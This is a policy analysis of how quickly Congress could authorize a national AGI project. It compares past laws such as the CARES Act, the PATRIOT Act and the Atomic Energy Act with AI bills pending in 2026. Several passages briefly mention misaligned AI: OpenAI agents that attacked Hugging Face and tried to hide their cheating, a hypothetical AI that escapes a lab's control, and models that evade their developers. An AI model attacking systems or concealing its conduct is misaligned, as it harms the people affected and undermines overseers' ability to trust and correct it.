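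The Act is therefore a fair guide to a program of contracts with willing labs. Without an emergency, 14 months from a first Senate vote to a funded law seems a reasonable guess. Congress could finish in a few weeks if members had an agreed text and a deadline they believed in. A bill for forced pooling of compute or nationalization would probably take more than 26 months under ordinary conditions, because its hardest parts have no counterpart in the CHIPS Act.

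## Laws that passed faster and laws that stalled

Congress can move much faster than it did on the CHIPS Act. In March 2020 it passed the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law, eight days after the first bill appeared. But it has failed for more than four years to pass a national privacy law that members of both parties say they want. The table lists nine enacted laws, from fastest to slowest.

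| Law | Trigger | First bill | Signed | Days from first bill | Days from trigger | Final votes | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | Covid-19 emergency declared, 13 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 | 14 | Senate 96–0, House voice vote | 335 |
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 20 September 2008 (draft) | 3 October 2008 | 13 | 18 | Senate 74–25, House 263–171 | 169 |
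| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 2 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 24 | 45 | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 | 131 |
| TikTok divestiture law | No single event | 5 March 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 50 | – | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 | 6 |
| Lend-Lease Act | Churchill's appeal for aid, 8 December 1940 | 10 January 1941 | 11 March 1941 | 60 | 93 | Senate 60–31, House 317–71 | 3 |
| Space Act | Sputnik launch, 4 October 1957 | 14 April 1958 | 29 July 1958 | 106 | 298 | Voice votes | 13 |
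| National Quantum Initiative Act | No single event | 26 June 2018 | 21 December 2018 | 178 | – | House 348–11, Senate unanimous consent | 12 |
| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 3 October 1945 | 1 August 1946 | 302 | 360 | Senate voice vote, House 265–79 | 21 |
| Homeland Security Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 11 October 2001 | 25 November 2002 | 410 | 440 | Senate 90–9, House 299–121 | 187 |

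The page counts are for the official printed laws, as listed in records such as U.S. Congress' *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001) and U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002). The rescue takes up about 43 of the 169 pages in the 2008 law, and the TikTok page count excludes the rest of the package it passed in. The homeland security timeline starts with the first bill after the attacks to create a new department, although one member had proposed a similar agency six months before the attacks.

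Much of the delay can come before Congress has a bill to consider. This Day in Aviation's *29 July 1958* dates the Eisenhower administration's proposal to Congress for a civilian space agency to 2 April 1958, 180 days after Sputnik. The House and Senate each passed a version in June, and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, settled the remaining disputes with Eisenhower after the July 4 holiday, according to NASA. Eisenhower signed the law 118 days after sending his proposal, so three-fifths of the time between Sputnik and the signing had passed before Congress received the proposal.

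Congress can also fund a program soon after authorizing it. The Lend-Lease Act, which let President Roosevelt supply weapons to Britain and other countries, authorized spending but did not provide the money. Eight days after it became law, the House approved $7 billion by 337–55, as AP (1941) reported, and the Senate followed within a week. Roosevelt signed the funding bill on 27 March, 16 days after the authorizing law, compared with a wait of 585 days for the chip program.

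### The fight over the military's role in atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act passed slowly even though the War Department had prepared for it. Department lawyers drafted a bill before Hiroshima, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, hoped to finish quickly and held a hearing six days later, with General Groves and the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant as witnesses.

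Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the May-Johnson bill. It allowed serving officers to sit on a part-time commission and threatened people who broke its security rules with up to ten years in prison, which frightened many researchers, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists organized and lobbied in Washington. People were in awe of them after the war, according to the National WWII Museum, and Congress had few other experts to ask. AI researchers could have similar influence over an AGI bill, especially if the project could not run without them.

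In the Senate, Brien McMahon's special committee held daily hearings until 20 December, when McMahon introduced a rival bill. *President and the Bomb* describes its first version as reflecting the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security rules were weak and the military's role too small. He also wanted the armed forces, not civilians, to keep the finished weapons.

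Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon on 1 February 1946, urging that a law be "enacted with utmost speed", and signed it exactly six months later. Later in February, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for military control, and McMahon's committee had to negotiate a compromise. It reported the bill on 19 April, and the Senate passed it on 1 June. The bill then went to the committee chaired by May, who had sponsored the competing version. That committee sent it to the House on 10 July with *Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (May, 1946). The House added amendments favoring the military and passed the bill ten days later, but a conference committee removed most of those amendments within the week.

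The United States could tolerate this delay. The Army kept running the bomb plants until the new commission took over on 1 January 1947, almost 17 months after Hiroshima, and no other country tested a bomb until 1949. During a similar dispute over an AGI project, the labs would remain in private hands and keep competing. If takeoff had already begun, they might finish before Congress decided who should be in charge.

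### The two-week bank rescue

The bank rescue began with a three-page proposal from the Treasury. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and the draft circulated the following weekend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*. The proposal would have let the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets.

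The U.S. Treasury (2008) draft bill of 20 September shows how much power an administration may request in an emergency. Under the draft, Treasury Secretary Paulson's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". A single clause covered funding by letting the Treasury borrow what it needed, with each payment "deemed appropriated" when Paulson made it. An AGI bill could copy that clause and avoid a separate appropriation, if Congress were willing to give up so much control.

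Congress was willing to provide the money but wanted more control. By Sunday 28 September, the bill had grown to 110 pages, according to PBS NewsHour (2008). Negotiators had added oversight bodies, limits on executives' pay and some review by the courts. They had also divided the $700 billion into installments and let Congress block the last $350 billion, but only by passing a resolution that the president could veto.

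The House rejected the bill on Monday, 228–205, five weeks before an election. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted against it. Stocks fell sharply during the vote, and the Dow Jones closed down 778 points, about 7 percent.

Two days later, the Senate revived the plan by putting it into H.R. 1424 (U.S. Congress, *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, 2008), a bill on insurance coverage for mental illness that the House had passed in March. Senators also raised the federal insurance limit on bank deposits to $250,000 and extended popular tax breaks, as ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) reports. On 3 October the House approved this version with 58 more votes than the plan had received on Monday, and President Bush signed it the same day.

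Two weeks understates the length of the whole response, because the crisis had been building for more than a year. The Federal Reserve began a new lending program in December 2007 that had reached $150 billion by September 2008 (Shah, 2013). Because it could do this without asking Congress, lawmakers had more time. No federal agency has comparable standing powers over frontier AI development.

The law also took effect unusually quickly. Paulson soon decided to buy shares in banks instead of mortgage assets, and the Treasury paid $115 billion to eight large banks on 28 October, 25 days after the signing. By comparison, the first large CHIPS award took 27 months. The Treasury could act quickly because it did not have to choose among factory proposals or build anything, and the banks needed the money.

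The broad wording of the bank rescue law let the president do what Congress had just refused to do. In December 2008, a bill to lend to the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler failed in the Senate. Eight days later, Bush announced that they would get loans from the bank rescue fund. The government eventually owned about 61 percent of General Motors. A short AGI statute written for contracts could similarly be used to acquire stakes in labs, and Democrats would probably think of that before voting for one.

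### How the TikTok law passed in 50 days

The TikTok law required app stores to drop the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the American business by a deadline. Earlier attempts had failed. Courts blocked an executive order that Trump issued in 2020. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2023 would have let the commerce secretary restrict foreign technology, but it lost momentum, partly because critics thought it gave the executive branch too much power.

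Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's China committee, then quietly worked on a narrower bill, which they introduced on 5 March 2024. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50–0 two days later, and the House passed it 352–65 on 13 March. TikTok urged users to call their representatives, but the many calls that followed seem to have convinced some members that the app was a threat.

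The bill then stalled for five weeks in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted changes. House leaders gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok and put the revised text into a package of military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House sent the package to the Senate as one bill, so a senator who wanted the aid had to accept the TikTok provisions. The package became law a week after leaders released the revised text.

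Much of the 50 days was therefore waiting time. The House took eight days, the final package took seven, and the other 35 passed with little visible progress. The aid money in the package had taken six months.

This law is the closest of the nine to a forced merger of AI labs, since Congress required a private company to give up a valuable business despite strong lobbying. But the main loser was a company from a country both parties distrust. ByteDance could sell the business and keep the proceeds, so Congress did not have to provide compensation. American labs would have domestic investors, employees in many districts and a stronger claim to fair treatment.

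The law also shows that a deadline has little effect if the president does not enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The transfer to a mostly American-owned venture closed only in January 2026, 21 months after Biden signed the law.

### Why one response to September 11 took ten times as long

The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, while the Homeland Security Act took 440 days under the same president. The PATRIOT Act expanded the government's surveillance and law enforcement powers. The Homeland Security Act merged 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees into one department.

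The administration had a draft of the first law ready eight days after the attacks, much of it based on powers investigators already wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) reports that the Senate and House passed similar bills on 11 and 12 October and settled their differences informally. The House debated the final text for one hour, according to ProPublica. Several surveillance powers were set to expire after four years, which made it easier for doubtful members to vote yes.

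Bush at first opposed creating a new department and announced his own plan only in June 2002, nearly nine months after the attacks. House leaders then moved quickly, sending the bill to a new select committee and 12 other committees on 24 June (Gressle 2003, *Homeland Security Act of 2002*). The other committees made their recommendations by 12 July, and the House passed the bill two weeks later. Strong leaders with fixed deadlines can therefore keep a dispute over committee jurisdiction from taking months.

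The Senate had no such deadline. It debated the bill through September, largely because Bush wanted more freedom to hire, move and dismiss employees, while Democrats defended the employees' union rights. The deadlock ended after Republicans won the Senate in the November election. On 13 November, the House passed a new version without committee consideration, and the Senate approved it six days later. Bush "largely obtained what he wanted", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003).

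Merging private AI labs would be harder than creating the Department of Homeland Security, because the agencies that Congress combined in 2002 already belonged to the federal government, as did NASA's predecessor in 1958.

### Bills that never finish

Federal privacy legislation has stalled despite wide support. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill 53–2, but it never reached the floor. A second bipartisan proposal failed in 2024. The latest is the SECURE Data Act, which Republicans introduced in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data, and would override most state privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Republicans Schedule Hearing on Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

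The hardest question has been whether a federal privacy law should replace stronger state laws. Businesses want one national rule, while members of Congress from states such as California don't want to weaken protections their voters already have. In *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, Kerry (2026) thinks the Republican bill has deepened the divide. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes a privacy specialist who considered the chance of passage this year "vanishingly small".

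Delay has also made a federal privacy law harder to pass. Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont's begins in 2028. Each new law gives another state a reason to resist a federal law that would override its own. An AGI bill could face a similar problem, because a later merger of the labs would disrupt more customers and investments.

The National AI Research Resource has far fewer opponents. This pilot program, which began in January 2024, gives researchers computing power, data and tools. A bill to make it permanent, the CREATE AI Act, was first introduced in July 2023 and expired at the end of that Congress. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) shows that members reintroduced it in the House on 26 March 2025. The Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026, 456 days later.

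MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that senators introduced their own version only on 29 April 2026. It has sponsors from both parties, but leaders have limited floor time and tend to use it for bills with a deadline. Researchers could keep using the pilot in the meantime, so waiting did little visible harm.

Few bills become law. President Trump signed the 155th public law of the current Congress on 3 December 2026, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026). Each chamber numbers its bills in order, and by the end of April the numbers had reached at least 8,413 in the House and 4,441 in the Senate. At most about 1.2 percent of bills have therefore become law (155 ÷ 12,854). The real share is lower, because members have introduced more bills since then and some of the 155 laws began as joint resolutions, which are numbered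 separately.

This figure understates how often the ideas in bills become law. Gressle lists six other bills that Congress incorporated into the Homeland Security Act, and none of them counts as a law of its own. Sponsors also introduce many bills as statements to voters and do not expect them to pass. An AGI bill with the president's support would have much better odds than one in a hundred, but nobody can calculate those odds from these numbers.

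Studying only enacted laws makes Congress look faster than it is, an error known as selection bias. The nine laws in the first table took a median of 60 days from first bill to signature. The median rises to 142 days when we add the CHIPS Act, which took 790 days, and two efforts that are still pending, the research resource (1,226 days so far) and privacy law (1,628 days so far, counted from June 2022). If we included every failed bill, there would be no median time to signature, because most bills never become law.

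The table also leaves out emergencies that produced no law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators proposed wider background checks for gun buyers, which about nine in ten Americans supported in polls. Four months later the proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The shock was as visible as any in the table, but gun owners' groups were well organized and many senators feared them.

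### What separates the fast laws from the slow ones

Five features were common among the fast laws. The ratings below are judgments, and the last two rows cover an AGI project as of December 2026.

| Law | Days from first bill | Visible shock | Draft from the executive | Ready vehicle | Broad delegation | Few organized losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | 8 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
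| Bank rescue | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 24 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| TikTok law | 50 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Lend-Lease Act | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Space Act | 106 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| National Quantum Initiative Act | 178 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Atomic Energy Act | 302 | Yes | Yes, but Truman dropped it | No | Yes | No |
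| Homeland Security Act | 410 | Yes | Late | No | Partly | No |
| AGI contract program | ? | Partly | No public draft | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Forced merger of labs | ? | Not yet | No public draft | Possibly | Risky in court | No |

A **visible shock** helps Congress act quickly, but it isn't essential, and both of the slowest laws followed one. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that many kinds of events lead to financial laws, often because one determined sponsor builds a temporary coalition. Gallagher did something similar with TikTok. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has increased pressure on Congress, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay a September recess until members passed AI safeguards. Congress had still not passed a major frontier AI law by early December. A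 merger would probably need a different shock, such as a lab admitting that it had lost control of an AI while racing its rivals.

Three of the four fastest laws were written into an **existing bill**, and none of the slower five were. Senators put the CARES Act into an old House bill about a tax on health plans. The newest law of this Congress also began as an unrelated House bill. The Senate replaced its text on 19 November, and Trump signed it two weeks later. Congress could create an AGI project the same way, by adding it to a funding bill, which it has to pass, or to a defense bill, which it nearly always passes. But leaders would hesitate to add a forced merger of the labs to a bill that keeps the government open, because the labs' allies might then block the whole bill.

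**Broad delegation** saves time because members can agree on a purpose without settling the details. The Lend-Lease Act was three pages long because it let Roosevelt decide which countries to help. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule found that Congress gave the executive large new powers after both the 2001 attacks and the 2008 crash. They attribute this more to politics than to legal limits. The Lend-Lease Act let Congress end Roosevelt's powers early through a resolution he could not veto, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes removed that safeguard.

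Divided government may be less of an obstacle than it appears. The four fastest laws all passed when no party controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. The bank rescue is the best parallel for 2027, because a Democratic Congress gave an unpopular Republican administration control over $700 billion. But Democrats could add conditions to the rescue, and rejecting it risked a financial collapse that would hurt their voters immediately. In 2027, they might reasonably fear an AGI project as much as the danger it was meant to prevent.

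The number of **organized losers** depends most on the kind of project. Labs with good contracts would probably support a contract program, although competitors left out would complain. A merger would turn the labs themselves into opponents. The TikTok law and Lend-Lease show that Congress can overcome organized opposition, but the Lend-Lease debate took two months even though opponents objected mainly to the risk of war and the president's new powers, not to losing their companies.

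A **draft from the executive** is the easiest feature to provide in advance. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury officials wrote a short plan called "Break the Glass" for buying mortgage assets or putting money into banks. Paulson's staff had therefore thought through the main choices before he went to Congress, though the plan didn't include a finished bill. A similar plan for AI could include draft text for contracts, shared computing and compensation, and name the lead department. The administration could prepare it now without asking Congress and keep it private until an emergency made members willing to consider it.

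## What Congress has proposed on AI and who would vote for it

None of the main AI bills before Congress would create a national AGI project. Several would create parts of one, usually for another purpose, such as testing dangerous models, sharing AI profits with the public or preventing anyone from building superintelligence. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

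| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, testing with nationalization as an option | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Ted Lieu (D) | April 2026 | House bill |
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | June 2026 | Discussion draft |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Pat Harrigan (R) | June 2026 | Amendment filed for the defense bill |
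| S. 4825, public ownership of AI companies | Bernie Sanders (I) | June 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | July 2026 | Sent to two House committees |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Greg Casar (D) | September 2026 | Unveiled |

### A bill that asks for nationalization options

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is the only one of the seven that mentions nationalization. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely.

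Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights when the department asked. A company that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. No other bill comes as close to letting the government obtain a frontier model, but the department could ask for the weights only for its tests. It would get no right to train the model further, and the company would keep its own copy.

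The ban on release covers only models that leave the developer's custody, a gap that matters in a takeoff. A lab that refused to cooperate could keep using a new model for its own research and pay the fine of about $365 million a year. That is little for a company spending tens of billions on data centers, and a lab that expected to reach superintelligence within months might well pay it.

The bill's timetable is slow too. The department would have 360 days to send Congress its detailed recommendations. If the president signed the bill on 15 January 2027, testing would have to begin by 15 April, but the recommendations could arrive as late as 10 January 2028. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies superintelligence between about May 2027 and April 2028, so Congress might receive the case for nationalization too late to act on it. The bill also authorizes no money. Changing its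 10^26 threshold would take a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president must normally sign.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would go much further on ownership, requiring any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to give the Treasury half of its equity as a one-time tax. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so existing investors would keep their shares but own only half of the company. Whenever the company later issued stock, including to its employees, it would have to issue the same amount to the government.

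A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or fair competition ahead of profit. However, with exactly half of the votes, the government could block a decision but not force one through. It could get a majority only in companies that underpaid the tax, because the penalty would raise its stake to 60 percent.

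The bill is also unsuitable for a merger because it bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate companies that compete in the same market. The commission could own half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI but could not vote to combine their research. Sanders wants to control what the companies do and share what they earn, but he has no evident interest in turning them into one program.

The money would not help an AGI project either. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives the fund's expected size. The bill lets Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, nearly three times what a project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would spend in a year. But it reserves that money for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care and education. Axios' *Bernie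 Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* points out that the bill also forbids selling the shares and does not explain where the cash would come from.

The bill covers data centers, chips and advanced robotics as well as the frontier labs, so the government would become a half-owner of much of Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Large companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, although the two are often hard to tell apart. The Congressional Research Service reports that companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500. Diluting their shares would reduce the retirement savings of many of the people the fund is meant to help.

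Courts might also block Sanders's proposal. He calls the transfer a tax, and the government does not compensate people for taxes. But the companies or their shareholders could argue that it takes their property, and the Congressional Research Service expects that they may challenge it. A bill that nationalized the companies with compensation would be easier to defend in court but far more expensive.

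### A ban that could cover the project itself

In September, Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed outlawing superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. The ban applies to any "person or entity", so unless the final text exempted the government, a national AGI project would become illegal as soon as it approached AGI.

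The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves them.

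Another provision of the bill could apply to AI that already exists. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design nuclear weapons. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A strict regulator might conclude that several current models have precursor abilities.

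Supporters of a national project would still most want to copy the pause, because no other bill restricts training by private labs. A drafter could exempt the federal program and keep the pause for everyone else. That would turn the sponsors' ban on superintelligence into a government monopoly on building it, so they would surely object.

### Testing centers, auditors and a study of the project

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI. The bill would make the Commerce Department's AI testing center permanent and license private auditors to check how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

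The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as evading its developer's control. It excludes risks from lawful federal activity. If the government were running the most powerful AI in the country, this exclusion could keep auditors from examining the largest risk. Anyone reusing the draft for a national project would therefore have to remove the exclusion.

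In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, two of the committees already competing over AI.

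Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* would also put the testing center into law, with $10 million for fiscal 2027. An AGI project with $128 billion a year would spend that amount in about 41 minutes. The bill would give the center no new power to regulate or enforce, and no agency could regulate a company using information that company had given the center. The center could still help a project that needed independent tests, but it would depend on labs' cooperation.

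Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* comes closest to the USCC's recommendation. It would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The Pentagon would have to consider the chain of command, the site, the staff and money required, and protection against Chinese spies. It would also look for gaps in its legal powers, plan how to work with AI developers and data center companies in a crisis, and consider borrowing from the Energy Department's secrecy rules for nuclear data.

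This would give Congress an executive-branch plan, as it had before passing several of its fastest laws. But the Pentagon's first report, due after 180 days, would mostly describe the new office, and the findings could take another 180 days. The Pentagon might also recommend putting itself in charge, and a dispute over military control delayed the Atomic Energy Act.

### Powers that no bill supplies

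The table compares the four proposals most relevant to a national project against what a statute authorizing the project would need. A dash means the text contains no such provision. The entries for the superintelligence ban are based on the sponsors' summary and public statements.

| Power | S. 2938 | S. 4825 | Superintelligence ban | AGI Preparedness Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body to run the project | Tests only | Votes shares only | Regulates only | Plans only |
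| Acquiring compute, weights and staff | Weights, for testing | Half of the equity | – | – |
| Antitrust exemption | – | –, and bars coordination | – | – |
| Control of outside training | Blocks release only | – | Pause, then federal rules | – |
| Secrecy and clearances | Classified testing | – | – | Would study nuclear rules |
| Flexible hiring and pay | – | Flexible hiring, capped pay | – | Special hiring authority |
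| Flexible contracting | – | – | – | – |
| Definitions and thresholds | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | Human-level ability | Expert-level ability in many fields |
| Rules on who may use the AI | – | Board seats | Approval before release | – |
| Sunset clause | Seven years | – | – | – |
| Money to build AGI | – | – | – | – |

The rows for the antitrust exemption, flexible contracting and funding are empty. No bill creates a body with authority to build AGI or gives the government control of data centers. Harrigan's amendment would help the Pentagon recruit and keep AI experts but would not move a lab's staff into a federal project.

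Congress could not fill the gaps by passing all four, because some of their provisions conflict. The superintelligence ban would forbid what the Pentagon was planning. Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed protections against AI's dangers. Unless the act exempted a national AGI project, the project could not build the data centers it needed.

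### What Congress has passed and what it has rejected

Congress has found it easiest to pass narrow AI laws against harms that nobody defends. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it 409–2.

Congress's most direct action on AGI so far is a planning requirement in the annual defense law for fiscal 2026. The law directed the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including toward AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Under Harrigan's amendment, Congress would go further and ask about a government project.

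The best-known rejection came in 2025. In May the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise fell through. Supporters tried to add a similar ban to the defense bill that autumn and failed again.

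An AGI bill would also face the dispute over state laws, since a federal project could hardly obey fifty sets of rules on training. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO labor federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation oppose the Great American AI Act's three-year override of state laws. A clause that exempted only the project from state law might avoid most of this opposition.

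The July attack on Hugging Face made members of Congress more willing to act on AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found broader support for regulating AI development but cautioned that legislation might still be slow. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

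### Where the main groups stand

Members do not divide neatly by party on AI, and some belong to more than one of these groups.

| Group | Examples | What they might like in a national project | What they would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the race | USCC, Harrigan | Speed, secrecy, federal money | Pauses and outside vetoes |
| Public ownership | Sanders | A public share of profits and control | Subsidies without ownership |
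| Ban or pause | Sanders, Casar | Power to stop private training | Building AGI at all |
| Testing and audits | Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu | Federal expertise and independent checks | Broad powers without safeguards |
| Free market | Cato Institute, Steve Scalise | Relief from state laws | Federal ownership, licensing |
| White House | Trump | Beating China, equity stakes | Regulation, international control |

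**Supporters of a race** can cite Trump, who said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China. But he has not asked Congress for a project, and unless he does, Republicans have little reason to write a bill that would cost more than a hundred billion dollars a year.

Some AI company employees, including an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer, publicly endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has joined Sanders in opposing data centers. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

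Democrats have not settled on a position. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, the House Democrats' AI commission refused to support it because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, promised to have a framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by the end of the year. The new majority could use that framework as its starting text. Several possible presidential candidates, including the governors of California and Maryland, have also announced AI plans, and competition among them may make it harder for the party to agree on one bill.

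**Free-market opponents** of heavy regulation are counting on the president's veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects members to want heavy-handed regulation, but notes that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono sees this as a chance for modest rules. Scalise, the House Republican leader who will lose his majority in January, opposes anything he thinks would prevent innovation and wants federal law to override what he considers bad local policies.

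The White House's position is harder to classify. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Axios described Sanders's bill as a "supercharged version" of what administration officials were already considering. The Congressional Research Service said the White House had released no details by July. Yet Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

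These views are partly compatible, because a stake gives the government money and influence without a new regulator, and the president can negotiate it company by company. When the government took a stake in Intel in 2025, Sanders welcomed the deal, while Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, called it a step toward socialism. The labs may also be open to the idea. Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and Anthropic's for a sovereign wealth fund, although neither quotation mentions giving up half the company.

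### What the polls say about government control

Americans want the government to regulate AI, but that does not mean they want it to build AGI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That preference fits poorly with a national project meant to build AGI quickly.

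The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults later that year. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has a stake in the result, but the Gallup finding is consistent with it.

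A voter who distrusts AI companies might want federal officials to take over, or might trust those officials even less. Neither the Gallup question nor the institute's asked people to choose between private labs and a national project, so the answers don't show that voters support nationalization.

Public opinion on data centers would be a more immediate problem. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Members of Congress could support the project and still oppose a data center in their own district.

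### Whether one bill could get 218 and 60 votes

The ratings below are for the Congress that convenes in January, assuming no new shock. They are judgments, since nobody has counted votes on any of these proposals.

| Bill | 218 in the House | 60 in the Senate | Trump's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with willing labs, with small public stakes | Likely, if leaders allow a vote | Possible | Likely |
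| Half ownership of AI companies | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Ban or pause | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Forced merger of the labs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain |

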